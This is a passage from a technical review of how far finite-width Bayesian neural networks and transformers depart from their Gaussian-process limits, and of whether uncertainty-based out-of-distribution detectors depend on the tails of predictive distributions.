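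$$\Big(1+\tfrac1N\,\mathbf s^\top\mathbf K\,\mathbf s\Big)^{-N/2}.$$

This is the exact expression for a linear layer, with the nonlinear network's kernel inserted. They observe that it has the form of a multivariate Student's t density and propose generalising the Gaussian process to a Student's t process. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the idea and describes the signals arriving at each layer with Student's t distributions.

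The description can mislead because s is the Fourier variable, not the output. Outputs with this characteristic function have the exponential tails of the linear network, not the power-law tails of a Student's t distribution. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) cites a proof that true Student's t predictions arise at infinite width under a different prior, in which the last layer's weight variance and the noise variance have inverse-gamma distributions. The paper's own theorem covers networks in which each unit's outgoing weights share a random variance. With Gaussian noise and an invertible random covariance, the infinite-width posterior is still a mixture over random kernels, so heavy tails can persist without any finite-width effect.

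Pacelli and colleagues apply a central limit theorem over training examples instead of the usual one over hidden units. They treat a weighted sum of one unit's activations across the n inputs as Gaussian, so the inputs must be numerous and weakly correlated, and weightings dominated by a few examples must not matter. The basic formula also assumes that the activation averages to zero, and the theory applies only while the network can fit the training set perfectly. They conjecture that the result is exact for one hidden layer, but deeper networks need a further Gaussian assumption.

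Under these assumptions, the noiseless posterior at a new input has the same mean as the Gaussian process and q\* times its variance, with the same q\* as for the linear layer. Writing s = a/n for the relative size of the labels,

$$q^*=\tfrac12\Big(1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha s}\Big).$$

As α goes to zero, q\* goes to 1, which agrees with Hron and colleagues' theorem for fixed data. At any positive α, q\* differs from 1 unless s = 1, however wide the network is. The relative variance of q still vanishes as n and N grow together, so the prediction becomes Gaussian in this limit too, but with a different variance than in the fixed-data limit.

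At α = 1, q\* is √s. If the labels give s = 4, the variance is twice the Gaussian-process value. An output 4σ from the mean under the Gaussian process is then only 2.8 true standard deviations away, and outputs beyond that point are 74 times as likely as the Gaussian process predicts. If s = ¼, outputs beyond the same point are about 4,000 times less likely than it predicts. With n = N = 1,000, the remaining excess kurtosis is below 0.01 in both cases and changes the probability of a true 4σ deviation by only a few per cent.

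The theory of Pacelli and colleagues agreed well with the measured test loss of one-layer networks on two image datasets, but their argument for deep networks was less secure. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, May 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier work, assumes that the random kernel of a nonlinear network fluctuates as it would in a linear one. The infinite-width kernel is then multiplied by L chi-squared scales, one for each layer. The 2022 theory instead placed the scales inside the kernel recursion. It also included a correction for activations with a non-zero average, such as ReLU, but Baglioni and colleagues argue that this correction disappears in the proportional limit.

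They first tested the assumption on the prior, using a biased sampling method to reach very improbable values of the overall scale. The predictions were close for networks with error-function activations, although large scales were slightly rarer than predicted at three and five layers. For ReLU, both large and small scales were more common than predicted. Some discrepancy is unavoidable even at a single input, because the approximation gives one ReLU layer an excess kurtosis of 6/N, while the exact value is 15/N. A single shared scale also cannot represent the ReLU example above, in which data on one side of zero do not determine the scale on the other side.

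The tests on the posterior used fully connected networks with 200 units per layer, up to about ten layers and α up to 2.5. Across three datasets, the theory explained 95 to 99 per cent of the finite-width effect on average training and test losses. These losses are average squared errors, so they depend on the mean and variance of the predictions and hardly at all on rare outputs.

The theory failed in two ways when both depth and α were large. On random Gaussian inputs, its error grew gradually with depth beyond three layers at α = 2.5. On an image task with little noise, ReLU networks with six or more layers behaved as predicted for a long stretch of sampling, then their training and test losses abruptly fell to much lower values. Four sampling algorithms reproduced the drop, and it became sharper as n and N increased together. Results from a sampler stopped before the drop would therefore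 appear to confirm the theory but would not represent the true posterior.

In Baglioni and colleagues' extension to convolutional networks, a matrix of scales replaces the single scale and reweights different parts of the image, so finite width changes the mean prediction for individual images as well as the variance. Tests on image regression with 125 channels and 500 training examples reproduced much of this image dependence. In a ten-class classifier, the theory overestimated many of the shifts in the mean.

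## How large is the effect in trained networks of the kind now in use?

The formulas so far describe fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, whereas language models are transformers with trained weights. Including normalisation, which almost all current language models use, in the calculation removes most of the substantial finite-width effect that the formulas otherwise predict from these models' published sizes. Training has larger effects, which the corrections to the prior do not describe.

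### The L/N ratio of current language models

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which its layers update one after another. The number of entries in this vector is the closest counterpart to N. Each layer contains an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately.

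The sizes below come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. The last column gives the excess kurtosis of an untrained ReLU network of the same width and depth, calculated from the exact formula for such networks.

| Model | Parameters | L | N | L/N | Excess kurtosis of a plain ReLU network |
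|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn Edge | 3.9 billion | 36 | 2,560 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 | 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 64 | 5,120 | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 48 | 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 0.013 | 0.20 |

The depth-to-width ratio L/N does not fall as models grow, because designers add layers as well as width. Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many parameters as Qwen3 8B but a higher L/N. To first order, a plain ReLU network with Kimi K3's dimensions has the same excess kurtosis as a single ReLU layer of 77 units. Over random draws of the weights, its output would exceed 4σ about 3.4 times as often as a Gaussian, and 6σ about 160 times as often. A hyperbolic-tangent network of the same size, at its stable setting, would exceed 4σ about 1.25 times as often as a Gaussian.

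These figures are rough because a transformer has no single width. In Kimi K3, each token passes through 16 of 896 small feed-forward networks, called experts, with 3,072 hidden units each. Domyn Edge has 9,728 units in each feed-forward block, but they are gated, which means each unit multiplies two signals. If one signal passes through a ReLU and the other is linear, the constant 5 in the variance formula becomes 17. A gated layer of 9,728 units then adds about as much kurtosis as a layer of 2,900 ordinary ReLU units.

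The depth L can also be ambiguous. According to Raschka, GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, for 106 layer applications per token. Because the second pass reuses the same weights rather than drawing new random ones, neither 78 nor 106 is clearly the right L.

Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, proved that networks with reused weight matrices still approach a Gaussian process. Their error bound is of order $N^{-1/2}$ in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The theorem requires Lipschitz nonlinearities, so it does not cover gated units, which multiply two unbounded signals and can therefore be arbitrarily steep. The bound also has an unspecified constant, so it does not give a tail probability for any particular model.

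### Normalisation removes the fluctuating scale

The plain-network estimate fails mainly because transformers rescale their activations. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector h by its root-mean-square size:

$$\hat h_j=\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_k h_k^2}},\qquad\text{so that}\quad \frac1N\sum_j\hat h_j^2=1 .$$

Suppose this is the last step before a linear readout with independent Gaussian weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The random variance S, which caused all the non-Gaussianity at a single input, becomes

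$$S=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_j\hat h_j^2=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2 .$$

With normalisation, the output's variance given the lower layers is constant, so the output at any single input is exactly Gaussian at every width and depth. This holds whatever the lower layers contain, including attention and gated units. Different outputs at the same input also become independent, whereas without normalisation they tend to be large together.

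The result follows directly from the conditional-Gaussian argument, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The readout weights are Gaussian and independent of everything below. Domyn Edge violates this because it uses the same matrix to embed its input tokens and to compute its outputs.
- The learned gains that usually follow RMSNorm are all equal, as they typically are before training.
- The small constant that software adds under the square root, to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible.
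- No nonlinearity follows the readout. One 501-billion-parameter model in Raschka's gallery caps its final scores at 30, which cuts off the tail altogether.

Many transformers, including Solar Open 2, normalise the input to each block and add the block's output to a running sum, the residual stream. A linear probe, a simple readout of a model's internal activations, often reads this sum without normalising it.

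To see what happens there, take L feed-forward ReLU blocks of this kind, each with M hidden units and Gaussian weights, and suppose that they contribute equally to the sum. Each block receives a vector of fixed length, so it cannot inherit a fluctuation in scale from the blocks before it. At a single input, each block adds a Gaussian vector that is independent of the previous ones, apart from a small fluctuation in its variance. A random linear probe on the sum then has

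$$\text{excess kurtosis}\approx\frac6N+\frac{15}{LM}.$$

The first term is the value for one linear layer, and the second term shrinks with depth. At Kimi K3's width, the first term is 0.0008, about 240 times smaller than the plain-network estimate. This calculation leaves out attention, but it shows that normalised inputs and a residual stream can stop depth from amplifying the fluctuation.

### Comparing two inputs

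Normalisation does not make the outputs at several inputs jointly Gaussian. With zero biases, the covariance of f(x) and f(x′), for given lower layers, is $\sigma_w^2R$, where

$$R=\frac1N\sum_j\hat h_j(x)\,\hat h_j(x')$$

is the cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors. R still varies from one draw of the weights to the next. The joint fourth cumulant of f(x), f(x), f(x′), f(x′) is $2\sigma_w^4\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which in a wide fully connected network of fixed depth is of order 1/N.

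The variance of f(x) − f(x′) is random and equals $2\sigma_w^2(1-R)$, so the difference has excess kurtosis $3\,\mathrm{Var}(R)/(1-\mathbb{E}[R])^2$. For one linear hidden layer and two inputs of equal length with correlation ρ, this is approximately $3(1+\rho)^2/N$. Without normalisation it would be 6/N for every ρ. Normalisation therefore halves the excess kurtosis of the difference for orthogonal inputs but doubles it for nearly identical ones. Normalisation could make a score that compares a model's responses to two similar prompts less Gaussian, although this particular effect is tiny at current widths.

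### Attention with a fixed number of heads

An attention block computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension n. A function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the block uses these weights to average the values. Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel.

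The dot product of two random vectors with n entries typically has size √n, so dividing it by √n gives an attention score whose variance stays fixed as n grows. The number of scores depends on the numbers of tokens and heads but not on the width, so widening the network does not average out their randomness.

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, derived the resulting distribution. For H heads and s tokens, one component of the output for token i converges to

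$$y_i=\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{s}A^{(a)}_{ij}\,v^{(a)}_j,$$

where the weights $A^{(a)}_{ij}$ come from applying softmax to Gaussian scores, and the $v^{(a)}_j$ are Gaussian and independent of the scores. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian, but its variance depends on them. This is the same mixture structure as before, except that S keeps fluctuating at infinite width.

With two uncorrelated tokens of equal variance and scores of variance 1, numerical integration gives an excess kurtosis of 0.12/H at infinite width, where H is the number of heads. With one head, the output passes 4σ about 2.4 times as often as a Gaussian, but with 96 heads, the number in Kimi K3, it does so only about 1 per cent more often. The constant differs for longer sequences, but the excess kurtosis still scales as 1/H. Because the attention weights cannot exceed 1, S is bounded for a fixed set of tokens, so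 the far tail still decays at a Gaussian rate, although Sakai and colleagues describe the limit as heavy-tailed.

The limit is Gaussian in two special cases that earlier theory used. One lets the number of heads go to infinity. The other divides the scores by n instead of √n, which sends every score to zero and gives all tokens equal weight. Neither matches common practice, although 96 heads come fairly close to the first case in the two-token example.

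In simulations with four tokens and two heads, Sakai and colleagues found that the output distribution approached the predicted limit as width rose from 16 to 1,024. The prediction also matched the simulations with 1 head and with 256 heads at width 256. They drew 50,000 samples for each distribution. A Gaussian sample of that size would include only about three values beyond 4σ, so the agreement is not evidence about rare outputs.

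Attention scores remain random even when the queries and keys are normalised. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an RMSNorm applied just before attention to each head's queries and to the entries that serve as both keys and values. This fixes the vectors' lengths, but the angle between a query and a key still varies enough to give a score of order 1.

The theorem covers a single untrained layer, and Sakai and colleagues call extending it to several layers challenging. If the fluctuations compounded as they do in a plain network, L/H would replace L/N. Qwen3.8 27B has 16 layers of standard attention with 24 query heads, so its L/H is 0.67, compared with an L/N of 0.013. However, residual connections and normalisation should weaken this accumulation too. If the model ends with a normalised Gaussian readout, the randomness from attention affects only the joint distribution over several inputs.

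### Weights with infinite variance

The infinite-variance weights that Neal considered cause a much larger departure from a Gaussian. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) cites a proof that networks with Gaussian biases and independent weights with finite moments of every order have a Gaussian limit. If the weights instead follow an α-stable distribution with α < 2, a suitably scaled network converges to an α-stable process. Stable distributions with α < 2 have infinite variance, and their tail probabilities fall only like $z^{-\alpha}$.

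*Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) shows that the limit is again a Gaussian with a random scale. Here each layer contributes a random positive factor that follows a stable distribution with index α/2, and these factors remain random even as the network widens.

For α = 1 the output at one input has a Cauchy distribution, whose tail no 1/N correction to a Gaussian could describe. A Cauchy variable scaled to have the same quartiles as a Gaussian passes the Gaussian's 6σ point 7 per cent of the time, compared with two in a billion for the Gaussian.

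*Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (2026) conjectures that averaging also fails in heavy-tailed networks that evolve over time, and its simulations agree with the conjectured limit.

Language models usually start from weights of finite variance, so the stable limit does not describe their initial state. Training might bring them closer to it, since *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) cites an observation that gradient descent can produce heavy-tailed weights. But a heavy-tailed prior describes how the output at a fixed input would vary between training runs, and a histogram of one trained network's weights shows only how its connections differ from each other. A few dominant weights could still matter for the tail over inputs, because when a unit depends on only a few incoming signals, its distribution closely follows theirs.

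### Training produces one network

Under some conditions, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. In *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, Naveh and Ringel (2021) used gradient descent on the whole training set with added Gaussian noise and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. If the steps are small and training runs long enough, the weights follow a posterior with a Gaussian prior, and the noise and weight decay set the variance of that prior.

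Developers do not train language models by sampling weights from a posterior. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using an optimiser called Muon for most of the weights. Muon adjusts each update matrix so that its singular values are all close to 1, which does not make the final weights a posterior sample. The initial weights need not be a random draw either, since the developers of Solar Open 2 initialised it with selected weights from its predecessor.

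Training also produces only one network. An ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, might have five members and so give five outputs per input. Estimating a one-in-a-million tail probability to within 10 per cent by simple sampling would take about 100 million networks, because the estimate needs about 100 rare events. Nobody can train that many language models, so nobody has directly measured their far tail over networks. We can infer it from smaller models or from theory, but only under assumptions that we cannot check in the tail itself.

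### Feature learning and the prior corrections

Hidden layers can adapt to the task during training, for example by giving similar hidden vectors to inputs that need similar answers. This is called feature learning, and it changes the kernel. In the Gaussian-process limit with a fixed dataset, the kernel stays the same during training.

Naveh and Ringel show how small prior cumulants can nevertheless lead to large changes. In their theory, the average prediction of a finite network is a Gaussian-process prediction fitted to shifted targets. The first contribution to the shift at input ν is

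$$\Delta g_\nu\approx\frac1{3!}\sum_{\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3}\kappa_{\nu\mu_1\mu_2\mu_3}\,\frac{\delta_{\mu_1}\delta_{\mu_2}\delta_{\mu_3}}{\sigma_\varepsilon^6},$$

where κ is the joint fourth cumulant of the prior outputs and $\delta_\mu$ is the remaining average error on training example μ. Each cumulant is of order 1/N, but the sum has n³ terms for n training examples. If many of them have the same sign, the shift can be large. Higher cumulants contribute sums with even more terms, so the whole series may matter. Naveh and Ringel found it crucial to go beyond the leading correction to obtain feature learning that was more than negligible.

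Their main example is a linear convolutional network that applies the same weights to separate windows of its input. The corresponding Gaussian process cannot use this weight sharing and treats the problem as a fully connected network would. With 30 windows of 30 numbers each and a target that needs one channel, they expect the finite network to need about 60 examples to learn and the Gaussian process on the order of 900. The theory agreed well with their experiments, even with few channels.

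They also found that finite width changed the variance much less than the mean, whereas in the fully connected networks of Pacelli and colleagues, noiseless posterior predictions kept the Gaussian-process mean and only the variance changed. The effect of finite width on predictions therefore depends on the architecture and the task, and cannot be determined from a kurtosis computed before training.

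Naveh and Ringel note that feature learning can persist in the infinite-width limit if the weights are scaled differently with width. A wide trained network can therefore differ from the fixed-kernel Gaussian process for reasons unrelated to its finite width.

The tests by Baglioni and colleagues also stopped at 2.5 examples per unit, whereas language models have widths in the thousands and training sets of trillions of tokens. Applying their theory to language models would therefore be a very long extrapolation.

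### Finite and infinite Bayesian networks compared

Small networks allow a direct comparison with the infinite-width prediction. Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width*, compared Bayesian networks that had one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units with their limiting Gaussian processes. They drew 200 one-dimensional functions for each setting of three kernels and sampled the network posteriors with a Markov chain method. They measured squared error and log-likelihood on test data. The log-likelihood depends partly on calibration, or how well a model's predicted uncertainty matches its errors.

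When the limiting Gaussian process did not match the process that generated the data, the finite networks could predict better, though their advantage shrank as width increased. To explain the advantage, Yao and colleagues decomposed functions from the prior into cosine waves of different frequencies. The 99th percentile of the wave coefficients was higher for finite networks, which suggested that these networks could adapt more easily to frequencies that the kernel underweighted.

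They tested this explanation by removing the high-frequency waves from the networks' prior, and the predictions worsened. At one cutoff, the filtered ReLU networks still outperformed the Gaussian process, while those with error-function activations did not. The result supports a role for high frequencies, but it does not isolate the effect of heavy tails, because the filter also changes the prior's covariance.

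These results are four years old and concern very small networks. Yao and colleagues did not measure how often a posterior prediction falls beyond 5σ or 6σ, and neither did Matthews and colleagues or, more recently, Baglioni and colleagues.

Average accuracy and likelihood on ordinary test sets cannot replace a direct measurement of the tails of the posterior predictions, because a one-in-a-million event barely affects either unless its error is enormous. This measurement may be feasible for small networks, since the kind of biased sampling that Baglioni and colleagues applied to the prior could also target extreme posterior predictions.

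## Does an uncertainty-based detector depend on the tail at all?

A detector would benefit from knowing the full posterior tail only if its score depended on the tail. Most scores depend on the mean and variance of the prediction, or on averages of bounded quantities, and rare draws of the weights barely change any of these. Finite width can still reorder inputs, but mostly those with nearly equal scores. The kernel, which the designer sets by choosing an activation function and a length scale, matters far more than finite width.

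### What the scores measure

A classifier produces one output per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into class probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) divides the common detectors into those that use the logits and those that use the features, meaning the activations of the last hidden layer. The most common logit score is the maximum class probability, and a low value marks the input as out-of-distribution. A typical feature score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the feature vector lies from the nearest class average after rescaling by the features' covariance. In their standard form, both scores come from one trained network and involve no distribution over weights, so the tail of a distribution over networks cannot affect them.

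Bayesian models and ensembles offer further scores. One is the variance of the output over networks. Another is the predictive entropy, which averages the class probabilities over networks and then takes the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k\bar p_k\log\bar p_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_k(x,\theta)].$$

The predictive entropy is high when the networks disagree, but also when they all give the same uncertain prediction. The mutual information, $H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p(x,\theta))]$, subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks and so measures only their disagreement.

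| Score | What it uses from the distribution over networks |
|---|---|
| Posterior variance | The variance |
| Disagreement (output variance) in an ensemble | An estimate of the variance from a few draws |
| Maximum probability or entropy, one network | Nothing |
| Maximum probability or entropy, averaged over networks | The whole distribution, through average class probabilities |
| Mutual information | The whole distribution, through two bounded averages |
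| Largest average logit | The mean |
| Feature distance, one network | Nothing |

For small ensembles, kurtosis also affects how noisy the variance estimate is. With five members, the estimate has a relative standard deviation of 71 per cent if the outputs are Gaussian and 73 per cent if their excess kurtosis is 0.2, so the noise comes mostly from the small number of members rather than the shape of the distribution.

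### ROC curves depend only on ranking

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, has a simple interpretation:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(X_{\text{out}})>s(X_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(X_{\text{out}})=s(X_{\text{in}})\big).$$

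Here $s$ is the score, $X_{\text{out}}$ a random OOD input and $X_{\text{in}}$ a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 to perfect separation. Another common measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95 per cent. Papers differ on whether "positive" means OOD or ordinary, which changes FPR95 but not the AUROC.

All these measures depend only on how the score ranks the inputs, so replacing the variance v with its square root, its logarithm or ten times its value leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The numerical values matter only when choosing a threshold, especially for a very low false-alarm rate.

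### When can finite width reorder inputs?

In a linear network of any width and depth, the random scale that remains after conditioning on noiseless data multiplies the Gaussian-process variance v by the same factor at every input. The predictive variance is a constant times v, and the distance from the mean to any given percentile is a constant times √v. Ranking inputs by either quantity therefore gives the same order as the Gaussian process, however heavy the tail is. The ranking is also unchanged in Lu's cosine network after one observation, where the correction varies between inputs but the corrected variance is an increasing function of the Gaussian-process variance.

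More generally, for a fixed dataset, the finite-width variance has the form $v_N(x)=v(x)\,[1+c(x)/N+\dots]$, where c can depend on the input in other ways. Suppose input a starts with a smaller variance than input b. To first order, finite width reverses their order only if

$$\frac{v(b)}{v(a)}<1+\frac{c(a)-c(b)}{N}.$$

The two variances must therefore already agree to within a relative difference of order 1/N.

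A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, no biases and a single number as input shows such a reversal. Suppose the prior variance of f(1) is 1, and we observe f(1) with noise of variance 1. If the observation is three standard deviations from zero, the finite-width correction raises the predictive variance by about 1.5 per cent at positive inputs and lowers it by about 0.2 per cent at negative inputs. A positive input whose Gaussian-process variance was lower than a negative input's can therefore end up with the higher predictive variance only if the gap was less than about 1.7 per cent.

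If N is 1,000 and c lies between −10 and 10, only pairs of inputs whose variances are within 2 per cent of each other can swap order. If we also assume that the AUROC is 0.8 and that the logarithm of the variance ratio between a random OOD input and a random ordinary one is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, finite width changes the AUROC by at most about 0.006.

The argument is weakest for inputs where v is very small. With noisy data, the networks in the posterior have different means, and the spread of those means adds a variance of order 1/N that need not shrink with v. But these inputs usually lie close to the training data and rank at the bottom, so reordering them rarely affects detection.

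The argument also assumes that the dataset stays fixed as the width N grows. When the number of observations is comparable to the width, the theory of Pacelli and colleagues multiplies every variance by the same factor, which preserves the ranking of inputs even if the factor is 2. Feature learning can reorder them, as can the matrix of scales that Baglioni and colleagues found for convolutional networks. Both change the effective kernel, which doesn't require a heavy tail.

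### Entropy and class probabilities

Class probabilities depend on the mean as well as the variance, and also on the shape of the distribution. For a classifier with two classes and a single output f, the averaged probability is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(f)]$, with $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$. If f is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, a standard approximation, used by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, is

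$$\bar p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

If a detector uses class probabilities, multiplying all the variances by the same factor can change how it ranks inputs. For example, an input with μ = 1 and v = 0.1 has almost the same confidence as one with μ = 2 and v = 8, about 0.73. Doubling both variances lowers the first input's confidence to 0.72 and the second's to 0.68. A finite-width change in the variance can therefore affect this detector more than one that uses the variance itself.

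The shape has less influence. With the mean and variance held fixed, adding the fourth-cumulant correction to the same approximation changes the class probability by at most 0.023 times the excess kurtosis. For one ReLU layer of 1,000 units, using the prior excess kurtosis of 0.015, that is about 0.0003. Rare networks also have little effect. Because σ(f) lies between 0 and 1, networks with a total posterior probability of one in a million can change its average by at most one in a million. They change the predictive entropy of a ten-class classifier by less than 0.00002.

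The tail matters among the most confident predictions. Suppose the output has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The averaged probability of the less likely class is then about five in a million, and most of it comes from networks whose outputs lie between 3 and 5 standard deviations below the mean. An excess kurtosis of 0.015 raises this probability by about 10 per cent. That could reorder the inputs that the detector scores as most familiar, but it would not bring any of their scores near a useful threshold.

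Experiments also suggest that the shape of the predictive distribution adds little useful information beyond its variance. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares the standard deviation of the predictions with the mutual information as OOD scores for a deep ensemble and four approximate Bayesian networks. The AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 0.005 for any model, while they range from 0.61 to 0.66 across models. The two scores could still rank some inputs differently despite their similar AUROCs.

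Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested the shape of the logit distribution directly. They trained approximate Bayesian classifiers on small subsets of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and drew 500 networks for each input. For MNIST, the logit of the correct class passed a normality test on only 2 of 1,000 images, and the joint distribution of the ten logits appeared to have several clusters on most images. Yet scores that used only the average logits worked best, while a Wasserstein distance between full logit distributions separated ordinary from OOD inputs poorly.

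The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Score | MNIST, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Largest logit, one network | 0.504 | 0.907 |
| Largest average logit | 0.935 | 0.926 |

Averaging over networks helped greatly on MNIST, but the Bayesian classifier was also more accurate there, at 95 per cent against 88. Raina and Schmah attribute the poor mutual information on CIFAR-10 to the simple Gaussian prior they used for that dataset. They approximated the posterior with independent Gaussian weights, so the shapes they found may not match those of the exact posterior. The experiment shows that the shape of the bulk was of little use, but it does not test the far tail, because 500 Gaussian draws contain only one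 or two values beyond 3σ.

### The kernel decides which inputs look unfamiliar

If finite width barely changes the ranking, the infinite-width kernel should predict how a finite Bayesian network behaves on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning tested this by comparing exact Gaussian-process regression with sampled posteriors of finite networks.

They began with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. For this kernel the prior variance is the same everywhere, and the training data reduce it by an amount that resembles a kernel density estimate, which is a sum of small bumps, one centered on each training point. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which suits OOD detection if OOD means improbable under that density.

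The ReLU kernel lacks both properties. Its prior variance grows with the length of the input vector, and its covariance does not simply decrease with distance. On a dataset of 20 points from two clusters in the plane, the ReLU variance followed the data much less closely than the RBF variance did. On a dataset of points on two concentric rings, ReLU networks showed low uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings.

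For finite networks, D'Angelo and Henning sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients of the posterior density to propose distant moves. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps and kept 1,000 samples. At moderate widths, the maps of posterior standard deviation resembled those of the corresponding Gaussian processes. Networks with cosine or RBF units, whose limiting kernels are close to the RBF kernel, had high uncertainty away from the data at finite width too. The comparison is visual and covers only the standard deviation, but that is the quantity that matters for a detector that ranks inputs by variance.

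They also compared two weight priors for the same one-dimensional regression network, one whose variance shrinks with width and one whose variance does not. The network fitted the data well under both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. Width can thus affect detection simply because the designer does not rescale the prior with it.

The image experiments used SplitMNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs. The model must distinguish the two digits in each pair, a task treated as regression with labels −1 and 1 and 1,000 training images per pair. With an infinitely wide ReLU network, the most uncertain test digit had a much higher standard deviation than the least uncertain picture of clothing from FashionMNIST. This comparison of two extremes shows that the scores overlap, but not how often.

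The average results are less favourable to the RBF kernel than the two-dimensional examples suggest:

| Kernel | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel is best on clothing and about as good as the others on digits. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to the fact that images close in Euclidean distance need not have similar content. The detector rejects some genuine digits when the length scale ℓ is short and accepts some clothing when it is long. Changing ℓ from 1 to 10 moves the AUROC on clothing by almost 0.1, roughly sixteen times the finite-width change of 0.006 estimated above. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier version of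 the work, acknowledges that its experiments covered only low-dimensional problems.

A kernel that predicts better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On data from a sine wave, a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But it extended the wave into regions without data with low uncertainty, so its uncertainty no longer marked those regions as unfamiliar. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the wave continues there.

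More recent work also finds that the prior matters. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that ensembles with a ReLU prior become confident between clusters of training data, where their predictions are wrong. Replacing the ReLU prior with a random-feature prior of adjustable length scale raised the mean AUROC on eight tabular datasets from 0.749 to 0.844. Doubling the length scale worsened detection but made the uncertainty correlate better with the actual errors. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 50 units stayed confident further outside the training data with ReLU than with some other activations.

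Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that a classifier's training task doesn't require it to learn features that separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.537. They argue that Bayesian averaging and ensembles do not remove this problem, because uncertainty about which known label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An exact predictive tail would not remove the problem either.

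### Good calibration does not imply good detection

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from D'Angelo and Henning. They found that infinite-width networks were well calibrated even on shifted data. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

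They compared a trained convolutional network with a Gaussian-process classifier that used the corresponding infinite-width kernel. Both learned from CIFAR-10, and the tests included images with artificial fog, house numbers from SVHN, and objects from CIFAR-100.

| | Trained network | Infinite-width classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.576 | 0.609 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
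| Calibration error, heaviest fog | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| Mean confidence, SVHN | 0.718 | 0.463 |
| Mean confidence, CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.474 |

The two findings are compatible because calibration depends on the confidence values themselves, while detection depends on how they rank the inputs. A classifier that assigned a confidence of 0.6 to every input and was right 60 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC as a detector would be 0.5. Conversely, a strictly increasing transformation of the confidence can make calibration much worse without changing the AUROC.

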